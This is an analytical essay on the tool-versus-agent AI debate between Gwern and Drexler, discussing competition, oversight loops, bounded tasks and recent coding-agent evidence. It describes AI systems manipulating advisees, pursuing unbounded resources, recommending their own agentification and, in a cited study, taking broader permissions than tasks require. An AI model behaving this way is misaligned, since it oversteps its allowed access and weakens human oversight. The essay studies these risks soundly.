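# Drexler's AI services and Gwern's case that tool AIs become agents

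## What did Gwern and Drexler each claim?

A Tool AI computes and displays information but leaves every action to a human. The usual example is a navigation app that draws a route on a screen. An Agent AI chooses and carries out actions itself. Developers typically train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the system learns by trial and error and a reward signal strengthens whatever behaviour earned it. For more than a decade, people who worry about very powerful AI have argued over whether the world could get its benefits by building only tools, or at least without building one all-purpose agent.

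The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools will lose out to agents. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, that superintelligent capability can come from many separate AI services, without an all-purpose agent. Their arguments bear on at least four separate questions: whether people will build agents, whether agents are more capable than tools, whether general capability needs a single agent, and whether agents seek resources without limit. Someone could expect agents to be widespread and very capable while still thinking that no single agent has to run everything or seek unlimited resources.

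### Karnofsky's tool

Both texts bear on a proposal Holden Karnofsky made in 2011, when he was evaluating the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, for GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. He discussed the institute by phone and email with the programmer Jaan Tallinn, who thought its work valuable. In that exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Karnofsky sketched a "Google Maps AGI" in a few lines of pseudocode. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a person can.) The program works out what the user wants, predicts the outcome of each possible action from a fixed body of data, scores the outcomes and picks the action with the best score. It then reports that action to the user without carrying it out.

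Karnofsky (2012) made the case for tool AI publicly in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a post explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. In his account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions would also score well. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can change the settings or ignore the result. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect such a program to trick the driver, because it has no overall quantity to maximise by doing so.

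He thought this should be "our default picture of how AGI will work". His main reason was that practically all existing software can run as a tool. He also suspected, less confidently, that intelligence involves listing and scoring actions before executing any of them, in which case a programmer can leave out the execution.

In the emails, he still agreed that the tool would be "an enormously dangerous entity", since it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. But he doubted that the software would be dangerous on its own.

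Tallinn thought the gap between tool and agent was too small to rely on, because anyone could attach a trivial "master" program that keeps querying the tool for the best next step and carries out each answer. His example was a program that queries the tool for which packets to send to the internet in order to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. He also pointed out that rival groups would feel pressure to cut the time their systems spend waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed that this pressure existed but thought it hardly mattered, because the first reckless owner of such a system would probably win before any contest developed.

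In the 2012 post, Karnofsky addressed the related objection that people will build agents in a race for power. He replied that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and that the remedy was security measures to stop them. This seems to concede a lot, because if tools stay tools only as long as people decline to convert them, then people's incentives matter more than the design of the software.

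The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a different doubt in *Superintelligence* (2014), in passages that Gwern quotes. A tool versatile enough to replace a superintelligent agent might need a very powerful internal search. If that search also planned its own work, it could find a plan that begins with acquiring more computing power and eliminating the humans who might interrupt it. Bostrom thought it would be better in that case to build an agent openly, so that the programmers can more easily see which criteria will determine its output.

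### Gwern's thesis

Gwern argues that restricting AI to tools would not effectively address the risk, because agents are better than tools at both acting and thinking. They are better at acting by definition, which makes them worth more money. A traveller, for example, wants to arrive, and good directions are only a substitute for that. Agents are better at thinking because the methods by which a system learns to choose actions in the world can also be used to choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and how to design the system itself. Gwern acknowledges that others had often made the economic point. His main addition is the claim about thinking, which implies that a tool would be less intelligent as well as slower to act. He therefore calls a world that uses only tools a "highly unstable equilibrium".

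Much of this depends on what counts as an action. Karnofsky distinguishes a tool from an agent by the last step of the program. Gwern counts almost any choice inside a system as an action, including which part of an image to process closely and which training examples to take next. By his measure, an image classifier that selects its own training examples has some agency, though it affects nothing outside the computer. Karnofsky could still call it a tool if it ends by displaying an answer. A reader can therefore accept some of Gwern's evidence that agency improves thinking without accepting the forecast, because that evidence is compatible with a world of tools in Karnofsky's sense.

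Gwern and Drexler classify even Google Maps differently. Gwern points out that so many drivers follow its directions that they change the traffic, that the resulting location data flows back to Google, and that Google (he assumes) constantly runs experiments on its users to increase usage. On this view, Google Maps has a reward, a set of actions and a stream of feedback, and he suggests calling it a "secret agent", though he is unsure how hard to push the point. The description works only if the company and its users are counted as parts of the system along with the software.

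### Drexler's thesis

Drexler starts from the services that AI systems provide. He defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Services typically deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. In his standard example, language translation, the system takes in text, returns a translation, and is finished. It might draw on deep knowledge of history, psychology or chemistry and still do nothing except translate. Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS, is his name for a collection of services that covers nearly every task, including developing new services.

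Drexler argues that a comprehensive collection of AI services would itself amount to general intelligence. In his account, agents are "a class of service-providing products" that AI development can produce, and AI progress does not depend on them. He reasons that if advances in AI let people automate human tasks step by step, people can also automate the tasks that make up AI research. AI can then speed up its own development without any system that rewrites itself. Drexler thinks there is no need for an AGI agent, meaning one general, self-modifying system that pursues goals in the world. He expects such an agent to be harder to build than a set of services, to arrive after them, and to add little that they do not already provide.

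Bostrom doubted that ordinary software could do all the tasks in a modern economy, because they are too many and too varied for people to write a special program for each, and some would change before the programs were finished. In Drexler's model, writing new programs is itself one of the services, which addresses this objection, although it is harder to say how well the services would combine.

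Drexler still expects some people to build agents. "People will want AI systems that plan and act in the world", he writes, and he warns that advanced services could make dangerous AGI agents easier to develop. He hopes, partly, that AI-run security services could restrain such agents.

Drexler counts some agents as AI services. His examples of services include driving cars and beating Go masters, and he says CAIS includes the development of "stable, task-oriented AI agents". A system that steers and brakes without human approval is both an Agent AI and an AI service. Drexler also agrees with part of the economic argument, that faster and better decisions can be a reason to hand tactical control to AI in markets and on battlefields. He expects people to keep the strategic decisions, where speed matters less, the stakes are higher and there is time to weigh advice.

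The two therefore conflict less directly than their titles suggest. Gwern mainly asks whether people will build agents and whether agents outperform tools. Drexler mainly asks whether general capability requires one big agent and whether high intelligence brings unlimited goals. They do disagree about the value of autonomy. Gwern sees a constant pressure towards more of it, while Drexler thinks the incentive to go as far as building a self-transforming agent is "remarkably small".

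### Goals and appetites

Drexler's view of appetites depends on two theses from Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. A system far more intelligent than any human could have the goal of curing malaria or of counting bathroom tiles, and its intelligence alone would not make it switch from one to the other.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that the same subgoals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, serve many different goals. A system meant to prove as many theorems as possible and one meant to produce as much steel as possible would both get further with more electricity and computers, and both would fall short if someone switched them off. If this holds for nearly all goals, a powerful agent is dangerous almost regardless of what its makers asked for.

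How far it holds depends on the kind of goal the system has. A maximiser, such as the steel-making system, always prefers more of what it values, however much it already has. A satisficer stops once a result is good enough, like a route planner that accepts the first route under thirty minutes. Tallinn drew much the same distinction in his 2011 emails. He wrote that a powerful optimiser would be safe only if it were "parameter-sufficing", both as a whole and in its parts, and had limited interaction with its environment. He added that a maximiser is easier to write.

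Drexler relies more on limiting the task than on having the system stop at a good-enough result. A bounded task is limited in scope and duration, and later or remote effects add nothing to success. A translation system can search for the best possible sentence, rather than a good-enough one, within a task that ends a second later. Drexler also uses one of Bostrom's theses against the other. He argues that if any level of intelligence can serve any goal, then a very high level can serve goals that end, and a system with such a goal need not protect itself or accumulate resources, since doing so would interfere with the service. He accepts that human organisations or AI agents that use these services may well pursue resources as hard as ever.

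### Who was answering whom?

Gwern wrote his essay in 2016 and has revised it since. The current version mentions GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and misdates Karnofsky's 2012 post to 2013. Drexler's report began as a series of documents that he shared online between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers. The institute published them together in 2019.

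The report's fifteen-page reference list contains no work by Gwern or Karnofsky. Drexler doesn't mention them in the acknowledgements either, though he thanks Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo, who both published replies to him. This is weak evidence about what he had read, because he admits to having made "little effort to assign proper scholarly credit to ideas". Still, it would be wrong to present the report as a rebuttal of Gwern's essay. Bostrom is the author Drexler repeatedly engages with by name.

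Gwern, in turn, later added a one-line entry for Drexler's report to his list of further reading, saying that Drexler thinks "narrow-domain tool AI will nevertheless win out economically". This description is about half fair. Drexler does make an economic argument, and Gwern is right that he makes it while accepting the spread of reinforcement learning. But "tool AI" is the wrong term for a model in which some services drive cars, and "narrow-domain" is hard to reconcile with the report's abstract, which describes new services "both narrow and broad".

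### A forecast and a recommendation

Gwern predicts that there will always be pressure to adopt agents, but he does not urge anyone to build them. He allows that regulation, fear of rare disasters or worry about someone hacking a whole fleet of drones may "slow or stop" their adoption in places.

Drexler presents CAIS as both a description and a recommendation. He says AI developers already build separate products that translate text, recognise faces or steer cars, and that they increasingly automate the development work behind those products. He recommends that they continue deliberately, because working this way makes it easier to avoid the classic dangers of a self-modifying agent. He calls it fortunate that current practice also helps with safety, since people adopt safety measures more readily when those measures don't hold development back.

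This makes CAIS harder to evaluate than a plain forecast. If a company trains one general system and has it run long projects unsupervised, Drexler's description is incomplete, but his recommendation might still be sound. Following it would then mean giving up some speed or efficiency, though. Drexler assumed developers would lose neither, and every developer who abandons the pattern because something else works better is evidence against that assumption.

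## Do competition and better learning turn tools into agents?

### The cost of waiting for a person

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern bases his economic argument on Amdahl's law, a rule for calculating how much faster a whole job gets when one part of it speeds up. Suppose a job takes 60 minutes of computing and then 60 minutes of human review. Making the computing 100 times faster cuts it to 0.6 minutes, but the job still takes 60.6 minutes. The whole job is not quite twice as fast, and human review takes up 99% of the remaining time.

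If the work that took a fraction p of the original time speeds up by a factor of s, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s). When p is one half, the whole job can't speed up by more than a factor of 2, however large s is.

As computing gets faster, keeping a human in the loop (a person who must approve the output before it takes effect) slows the job by a larger factor, even if that person works as quickly and carefully as ever. At the start, dropping the review would have cut the job from 120 minutes to 60, making it twice as fast. Once the computing takes 0.6 minutes instead of 60, dropping the review would cut the job from 60.6 minutes to 0.6, making it 101 times as fast. Gwern concludes that owners may eventually replace the human with an AI that is worse in many respects but much faster or cheaper.

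One of Gwern's cases is high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If people account for half the delay in each decision, faster software can at most double the firm's trading speed. Profitable firms therefore keep people out of these decisions, and when something goes wrong, staff struggle to find the problem before the losses mount. He cites Knight Capital, whose faulty trading software lost it hundreds of millions of dollars within an hour in 2012.

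His other main case is advanced chess, in which a person and a program play as a team. It is about mistakes more than speed. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions, and their choices still won many games. But around 2007, by Gwern's account, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick. People now mostly prepare openings for the program.

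Chess suits Gwern's argument unusually well because its rules determine who has won. In a hospital or a ministry, people also disagree about what counts as a good result, and deciding that may be part of the reviewer's job.

Owners can also have only some of the work reviewed. If the reviewer checks one job in ten, the average falls to 6.6 minutes. Amdahl's law can also favour keeping the reviewer, because the pressure to remove review is strong only where the rest of the process is already fast. A drug company whose clinical trial takes three years would gain almost nothing by saving an hour of human review at the start.

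### Which decisions can wait?

Drexler expects people to keep making strategic decisions even as AI takes over tactical ones, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options and let a person choose. He points out that people can deliberate slowly over a plan for fast action, as US officials have done in revising nuclear strategy over decades, though it provides for very swift counterstrikes. In an emergency, a leader could still scan a list of good options and choose by instinct.

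This protects the leader's control only if the adviser presents the options honestly. Drexler observes that an adviser optimised for results will tend to give manipulative advice, because advice that nobody follows achieves nothing. He suggests optimising instead for the results expected if the client follows the advice. These expected results do not depend on how likely the client is to follow it, so the adviser gains nothing by being persuasive. However, he concedes that competition may favour the most appealing adviser over the most accurate one. Gwern later added a note about a similar problem at OpenAI, where raters of GPT-3 and GPT-4 output were easily misled by text that was fluent but wrong.

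For AI research itself, Drexler distinguishes participation, guidance and monitoring. Participants work inside the research loop and may slow it down. Those who guide the research set objectives and assess results, while those who monitor it watch for signs of trouble so that someone can intervene. Drexler argues that people can do both from outside the loop, letting the research run at full speed. In the example above, the job would finish in 0.6 minutes and the reviewer would read about it afterwards.

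That works as long as the reviewer can react faster than damage builds up, which was not the case at Knight Capital. Drexler answers that basic research need not affect the outside world directly, since a new training algorithm does little until someone builds a product with it. But he doesn't discuss the products here, and most of Gwern's economic examples are products.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who discussed the model with Drexler several times, raised a harder case in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He imagines a chief executive who can no longer improve on one AI's strategic advice or another AI's execution of it. Ngo writes that there is then "no reason to have that CEO any more". He expects the separate systems to merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. He reports that Drexler agrees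 this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

Drexler's point about excellent options explains why keeping the executive might do little harm, but it does not explain what the executive would add. He relies instead on motive, predicting that senior decision-makers will keep their authority "unless forcibly dislodged", but a board can remove a chief executive. How much delay matters also depends on competitors. If every company takes a month to decide on an acquisition, a week of human thought does little harm, but if rivals start deciding in an hour, that week becomes a serious handicap. Drexler thinks that events demanding superhumanly fast changes of strategy will be rare. He may be right about surprises, but steady competition could create the same need for speed.

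Stuart Armstrong described another route from tool to agent in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they control. The AI is one of those resources, so for almost any goal the best plan may be to turn it into an agent with that goal. The plan could do this indirectly, by arranging for people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

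In the comments on the post, one person objected that a tool told to do a finite task and then stop would not create an agent that carries on. Another replied that a program can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still be to build an agent. Armstrong's argument depends on Gwern's, because a good planner would recommend an agent only if agents achieve more. Armstrong adds that the system people hoped to keep as a tool might make this recommendation itself, though a person would still have to accept it.

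### Does acting improve thinking?

Gwern's second argument is that agents also think better. He supports it with research in which a system, or an algorithm training it, makes choices that designers would otherwise fix in advance, and he groups these choices by level.

| Level | What the system chooses | Effect outside the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Within a computation | Which parts of the input to concentrate on, how long to keep computing, what to fetch from memory | Usually none |
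| In training | Which examples to use next, how much to adjust after an error | None |
| In choosing data | Which new examples to request | Usually small, such as asking a person for a label |
| In designing the network | How many layers to use, of what kind, with what settings | None |
| In the world | Which experiment to run or which movement to make | Possibly large |

A system that chooses its own data, which is called active learning, can need far fewer labelled examples. Gwern cites a theoretical result from a survey by Burr Settles in which active learning on a toy problem reduces the number of labelled examples needed to reach an error of ε from order 1/ε to order log(1/ε).

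In a simple version of the problem, points lie on a line from 0 to 1, and a hidden threshold separates the "no" points below it from the "yes" points above it. If the examples arrive at random, the interval that could contain the threshold shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to their number, so an error of one in a thousand takes about a thousand labels. A learner that chooses its examples can request the label of the midpoint, discard the half that cannot contain the threshold, and repeat. Each label halves the interval, so ten labels are enough. An error of one in a million takes about twenty labels this way, compared with about a million for random examples.

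The halving method needs correct labels and a single clean boundary, which real problems rarely have. Noisy labels can remove much of its advantage. Gwern's own figures for adaptive experiments are more modest, with possible gains of 50% or more over simple designs. Gains of that size could still save a lot of money when each example requires a laboratory test.

Gwern's best-known example of learning by acting is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. It first learned to predict the next move in a collection of human games, then played against itself, which by Gwern's account took it from professional to superhuman strength. Self-play produced positions that never appeared in the human games. Gwern notes that programs trained only on human games can respond badly to moves so poor that no human in the data would have played them. Similarly, he says a collection of random robot arm movements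 would probably contain no successful grips, so a robot has to try a movement, learn from it, and try a better one.

AlphaGo also shows the limits of this evidence. It practiced entirely inside a simulation of a game with exact rules. Someone could use the finished program as an adviser that displays its recommended move, which would make it a tool in Karnofsky's sense, and it would keep all the skill it had gained by acting.

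The argument is stronger where a system needs new information while it works. A coding agent can run a test to find out whether its repair worked, instead of only displaying the repair and waiting for someone else to try it. Even then, the agent may need access only to an isolated copy of the software, not the live system.

### The superset proof

Gwern also offers what he calls a "trivial proof" that agents can always match or beat tools. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, so it can do everything a tool can, and more. Write T for the set of policies (ways of behaving) open to a tool, A for the larger set open to an agent, and V(π) for how well a policy π performs. Since A contains everything in T,

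max V(π) over A ≥ max V(π) over T.

The best tool policy is also available to the agent, so the agent's best policy cannot be worse. This is true of the best possible policies, but developers have to use the ones their training finds. Gwern acknowledges part of this when he assumes enough data for the agent to learn when to stop acting, and a long enough horizon for the benefits of exploring to outweigh the losses. With little data or time, having more options can make a good policy harder to find. Gwern also says that reinforcement learning is "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch".

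The result also depends on what V includes. Suppose a tool earns its owner 100 a year, while an agent earns 110 but has a 1% chance each year of an accident costing 5,000. The agent is better on earnings alone, but its expected value falls to 110 − 50 = 60 if V includes the accident. The inequality still holds, since a perfect agent would avoid the accident, but nobody can buy a perfect agent. The owner may still prefer the agent if the accident would mostly hurt other people. The proof is therefore a better guide to what buyers will want than to whether everyone is better off.

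### Did prediction do most of the work?

Drexler and Gwern both cite experiments in which researchers used reinforcement learning to design neural networks or to teach a network where to look in an image. Gwern treats these as evidence that agency improves intelligence. But Drexler points out that the products need not be agents, since the training system runs the trials and the finished product might only classify images.

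Drexler therefore sees reinforcement learning as a way to build AI services. Whether many services can replace one general system is a separate question. He also warns that some uses of the method could be unsafe. For example, a system with internet access and the objective of maximising the money flowing into certain accounts might bet on a fall in prices and then crash a power grid.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak made a different reply after the arrival of large language models, which learn by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. He did not dispute that people would build useful agents, but he argued that most of the agents' intelligence would come from prediction on static data. He called the trained predictor an "intelligence forklift" and estimated that training it took 99.9% of the computing used to build GPT-3.5. A light "adapter" then turned the predictor into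 a chatbot, and a similar layer could turn a predictor into an agent.

Barak's reasoning rests partly on how often a system gets feedback. A system trained on text gets a right answer to learn from at every word, while an agent may take many actions before it finds out whether it succeeded. Training on trillions of examples is therefore practical for text but far too slow for an agent's actions. This is a good objection to the claim that tools must be less intelligent than agents, but it doesn't weaken the economic argument, since a cheap adapter makes it easier to turn a tool into an agent.

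Gwern partly answers this in later notes, where he writes that the danger of agent-like planning inside a tool seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate agents. He adds that learning by imitation is a form of reinforcement learning, because the text records the choices of people, who are agents. That helps explain why language models adapt so readily to taking actions. But if predicting a fixed body of text counts as reinforcement learning, almost nothing could be evidence against the thesis that every hard problem becomes a reinforcement learning problem.

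The post *AGI isn't just a technology* accepts Gwern's case and adds that agents can set themselves explicit subgoals, which helps with hard problems. One commenter replied that language models showed "a very surprising lack of agency" for their intelligence, and that theorists had not predicted this. Another answered that within weeks of getting access to OpenAI's model in June 2020, someone had connected it to a command line and tried to make it autonomous. The first commenter was describing how the models behaved when left alone, while the second was describing what people immediately did with them.

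### Agents in use

In 2023, eleven years after Karnofsky's post, a commenter in a discussion called *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction?* judged both sides fairly wrong, because AI had become much more general than the tool camp expected but remained "extremely non-agentic". Another commenter expected agents by default, and promised to admit a serious error if the best systems were still "basically autocomplete" in five years.

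Gwern was right that people would build agents and that many users would choose them. Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent for writing software, in February 2025. OpenAI followed with Codex CLI in April, and Google with Gemini CLI in June. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that all three companies then had a program that could edit files and run commands for a user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, more than doubled between late 2025 and June 2026.

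The evidence on learning is more mixed. From late 2024, developers increasingly succeeded with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as writing programs that must pass tests. OpenAI's o3 was an early reasoning model that learned to use tools this way, so Barak's 99.9% figure is a poor guide to later models. But developers still start with a predictor trained on text and then add trial and error, much as DeepMind did with AlphaGo. Gwern was right that acting adds something important, but an agent could still get much of its knowledge without acting, as Barak argued.

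Claude Code is also a direct test of how long people stay in the loop. It originally required approval before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced an automated alternative, explains that with so many requests "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". As Amdahl's law implies, the human reviewer limits how much time automation can save.

Many users had already stopped reviewing permission requests closely. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of them, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate could reflect careful reading. To check, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it, and the rate fell to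 about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product, but the gap is large. In August 2026, the company began making the automated check the default.

Anthropic says that business users of the automated mode submit about 25% more finished changes to their code, a much smaller gain than the factor of 101 in the example. Even that figure may partly reflect who chose to use the mode. Approving commands was only one of the human steps, and people still had to decide what they wanted and check the finished work.

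On those larger decisions, the evidence so far fits Drexler's forecast better. The users who approved 97% of individual commands rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed. In about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions.

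Experienced users seem to move from approving each step to monitoring the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which these users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. This is close to Drexler's idea of oversight from outside the loop, although here the agent is working on real projects.

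None of this yet tests Ngo's case, because these users could often still improve on Claude's plans. In Anthropic's sessions, people who knew more about the subject succeeded more often, with most of the difference between novices and everyone else. The figures also exclude the work that Claude Code does without a person taking part, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of the total, so people probably make a smaller share of all decisions than they do in these sessions.

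## Does a bounded task keep an AI system's demands bounded?

Coding agents already carry out long jobs with little human review, so it matters whether limiting an agent's job also limits the resources it acquires to do that job. Gwern's case for agency doesn't settle this. The superset argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* applies to any measure of performance, including one that rewards fixing one bug and nothing afterwards. Gwern does warn that agents can do harm by taking wrong actions, but an agent can take a wrong action by mistake, without seeking resources.

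### Drexler's argument

Drexler starts from the limits of instrumental convergence. Bostrom claimed that it holds for a wide range of goals, not all goals, and his discussion suggests that it applies only to agents whose goals "concern the future". Drexler takes this to mean goals of indefinite scope and duration. Google's translation system, by contrast, has no goal beyond translating the current sentence, and that would remain true no matter how intelligent it became.

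Drexler then argues that essentially all practical tasks have limits of this kind or could easily have them. These include the work around a service, such as asking users what they want, choosing and configuring a system for them, and checking its quality. People expect these jobs to finish without undue cost or delay. By the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligent system could do them just as a simple one could.

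The last step in Drexler's argument is that when a task has limits, acquiring resources for later, or planning how to, wastes computing time because it adds nothing to the result. Developers who select for efficiency will tend to select against both, so he writes that well-optimised components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Just as optimising a car for racing makes it useless as a bus, he thinks strong optimisation for a task can make a system safer.

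According to Drexler, a task keeps an AI system's demands bounded only if its objective is limited in space, time and scope, and penalizes both resource use and side effects. A narrow goal alone is not enough. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking, around 1990, that a system meant to play the best possible game of chess could benefit from converting every resource it could reach into chess-playing machinery.

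Drexler predicted that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, because optimisation would strip out abilities the task did not need. That prediction has not held up well, since people now use the same language models to translate, plan trips and write code. This weakens his claim about abilities more than his claim about goals, because even if a model can plan a trip, a trip would not help it translate a sentence.

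### How much depends on the price

An invented example shows how much of the argument depends on counting the resources a task uses. Suppose a system uses r units of computing on a task, and the result is worth 100(1 − e^(−r)). One unit gives a result worth about 63, two units about 86 and three units about 95. More computing always raises the value, but never above 100.

If each unit of computing costs p, the system should maximise 100(1 − e^(−r)) − pr. It should stop when a little more computing adds only as much value as it costs, which happens when 100e^(−r) = p, or r = ln(100/p).

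| Rule | Units of computing | Value of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise, at a price of 20 per unit | 1.6 | 80 |
| Satisfice, stopping at a value of 90 | 2.3 | 90 |
| Maximise, at a price of 5 per unit | 3.0 | 95 |
| Maximise, at a price of 0.05 per unit | 7.6 | 99.95 |
| Maximise, at no price | No limit | Approaches 100 |

The goal is equally finite in every row. The price or the stopping rule limits the demand for computing, and a maximiser that gets computing for free always gains a little from using more.

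The example is fairly encouraging for Drexler, because even a small price greatly limits how much computing is worth using. Cutting the price a hundredfold, from 5 to 0.05, raises the best amount of computing only about two and a half times, though other curves would give other figures. Drexler also points out that developers need not use the market price and can give computing whatever weight in the objective produces the system they want.

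But the penalty for using resources has to cover everything the system can obtain. If it can use a stranger's computers and its objective doesn't count the stranger's loss, the objective gives it no reason to limit that use, however much its owner pays for electricity. The developers would have to foresee this or notice it during training.

### Thirty-two paperclips

A footnote in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) illustrates this problem with an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. The agent could build them and then use extra resources to check repeatedly that there were 32 and that they met the specification. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but the agent would keep checking, and acquiring the resources to do so, as long as no other action had a higher expected value.

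The curve in the example also fits this case if e^(−r) is the chance that a mistake remains after r units of checking. At a price of 5, the agent stops checking when that chance falls to 5%. With no price, it never stops, because the chance never reaches zero.

Bostrom says a bounded task could still lead to unbounded demands "if there were no relevant cost to the agent", while Drexler's argument assumes that there is a cost. The two claims are therefore compatible, and in practice the disagreement is over how reliably developers will build that cost in. A deadline would also help, because if the goal is to have 32 paperclips at noon, nothing the agent does after noon can affect its success, though it could still use a lot of resources before then.

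A satisficer might seem to avoid the difficulty. Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that satisficers are less safe than they look. Write U for the quantity the system cares about and E for its expected value. Then, in general,

E(U, if a maximiser of U exists) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer of U exists),

because a maximiser always makes the choice with the highest expected U and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. A satisficer that can rewrite itself therefore has an easy way to reach its target, which is to become a maximiser.

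A commenter gave an example based on a game show. A contestant with a target of 9 paperclips faces a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns that down she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she can expect an average of 8.5, which is below her target. She can raise that average to 9, and so meet her target, only by becoming a maximiser, who would hold out for 10.

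Another commenter objected that the contestant still values the tenth paperclip and merely has a rule against pursuing it. If nine paperclips were worth as much to her as ten, she could expect 8.5 either way and would have no reason to change. Armstrong answered that such an agent is a maximiser whose utility has an upper limit. The footnote's point applies to this kind of agent too, since it could count its nine paperclips for ever. The two eventually agreed that they were arguing mostly about definitions.

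The more practical weakness is that a satisficer's rule does not determine which acceptable option the system picks. The system could rent 2.3 units of computing, or it could build a resource-hungry helper that delivers the same result and then keeps running. One commenter considered this the real danger, because building such a helper is often a simple and effective way to get a job done. Drexler's conditions handle this better than a stopping rule does because they penalize side effects, including the helper's, but someone still has to specify which side effects count.

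### Scoring an adviser

An AI system can also acquire more influence over people than its task requires. Drexler proposes scoring advice by its results if the client follows it, which removes one reason for an AI adviser to seek that extra influence.

Suppose an adviser has a plan worth 10 if the client carries it out. The client has a 50% chance of accepting it if the adviser presents it honestly, and a 90% chance if the adviser is manipulative. An adviser scored on actual results expects 5 from honesty and 9 from manipulation. It would even expect more from manipulating the client into a worse plan, worth 8, than from presenting the good plan honestly, because 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. An adviser scored only on what happens once the client accepts gets 10 for the good plan and 8 for the worse one, however it presents them.

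This scoring affects only how a plan is presented. In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong worried about a plan that turns the tool into an agent. That plan would still score highest if it achieved the most once accepted. Drexler accepts that the options themselves have to be good. Commercial pressure towards appealing advice also remains, and he compares its results with news, where the stories that attract the most attention are often false.

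### Drift without a planner

Drexler expects a world of AI services to acquire resources, improve its technology and protect its own working parts. He calls these tendencies "tropisms", a word biologists use for movements such as a plant's growth towards light. They come from many local incentives, and no part of the system has to plan the overall result. People tend to keep software that provides a valuable service. Services that earn money get more computers, though he notes that theft and fraud can bring in resources too.

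Drexler draws a comparison with the global economy, which already pursues all of these ends. It can be useful to talk as if an economy or an ecosystem had a will, but he thinks it is a mistake to infer that it will scheme like a single agent. He calls it "essentially circular" to argue that a diffuse system would make itself into an agent to pursue these subgoals, because only an agent would have that motive.

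This is a reasonable reply to the fear of one hidden planner, but it is less reassuring about total consumption, because bounding each task doesn't limit the number of tasks. In the invented example, each job uses about three units of computing, so a million jobs use about three million, and cheaper computing will probably lead people to order more jobs. Limiting the total would require something else, such as a tax or a cap on electricity, which would regulate people and companies more than any machine's goals.

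### Money

Some owners will not want a bounded task. Drexler's hardest case is his money-maximising system that might crash a power grid, an example he calls "unpleasantly realistic". Elsewhere he warns of enormous risks from autonomous corporations that maximise profit without constraint. He also mentions open-ended wealth maximisation as something bad actors might use AI for.

A reader objected to him online that many ordinary owners want this. The reader argued that services can do everything the productive economy needs, but that a person who just wants more money would get enormous value from an agent that earns it with little or no supervision.

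The objection is strong because the price of computing no longer limits how much the system uses. If each unit costs 5 and brings in 6, every extra unit adds 1 to profit, so the system has reason to expand until returns fall or someone stops it. An owner could still give it a fixed budget, a deadline and a list of permitted trades, but whenever those limits held the system back, they would cost the owner money. The competition that pushes owners to remove people from decisions would therefore also push them to loosen the limits.

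Drexler writes that it is hard to think of a *bounded* human goal that anything else could serve more readily than bounded services. That may well be right, but some human goals, such as making as much money as possible, are not bounded.

### What models do with limited tasks

Researchers have recently begun to measure whether AI agents take more access than a task requires. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, any of which could do the job. Three had narrow permissions and three had broad ones. For a question about a calendar, for example, one tool might read only the calendar while another could also open the user's emails and files. The researchers also made the narrow tools fail temporarily, with faults such as connection errors, to see how the models would respond.

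Six of the eleven models used a broad tool in more than 30% of the tasks when a suitable narrow one was still available. Qwen3-8B, a small model, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Failures made the use of broad tools much more common. GPT-5.2 picked a broad tool straight away in 5 tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

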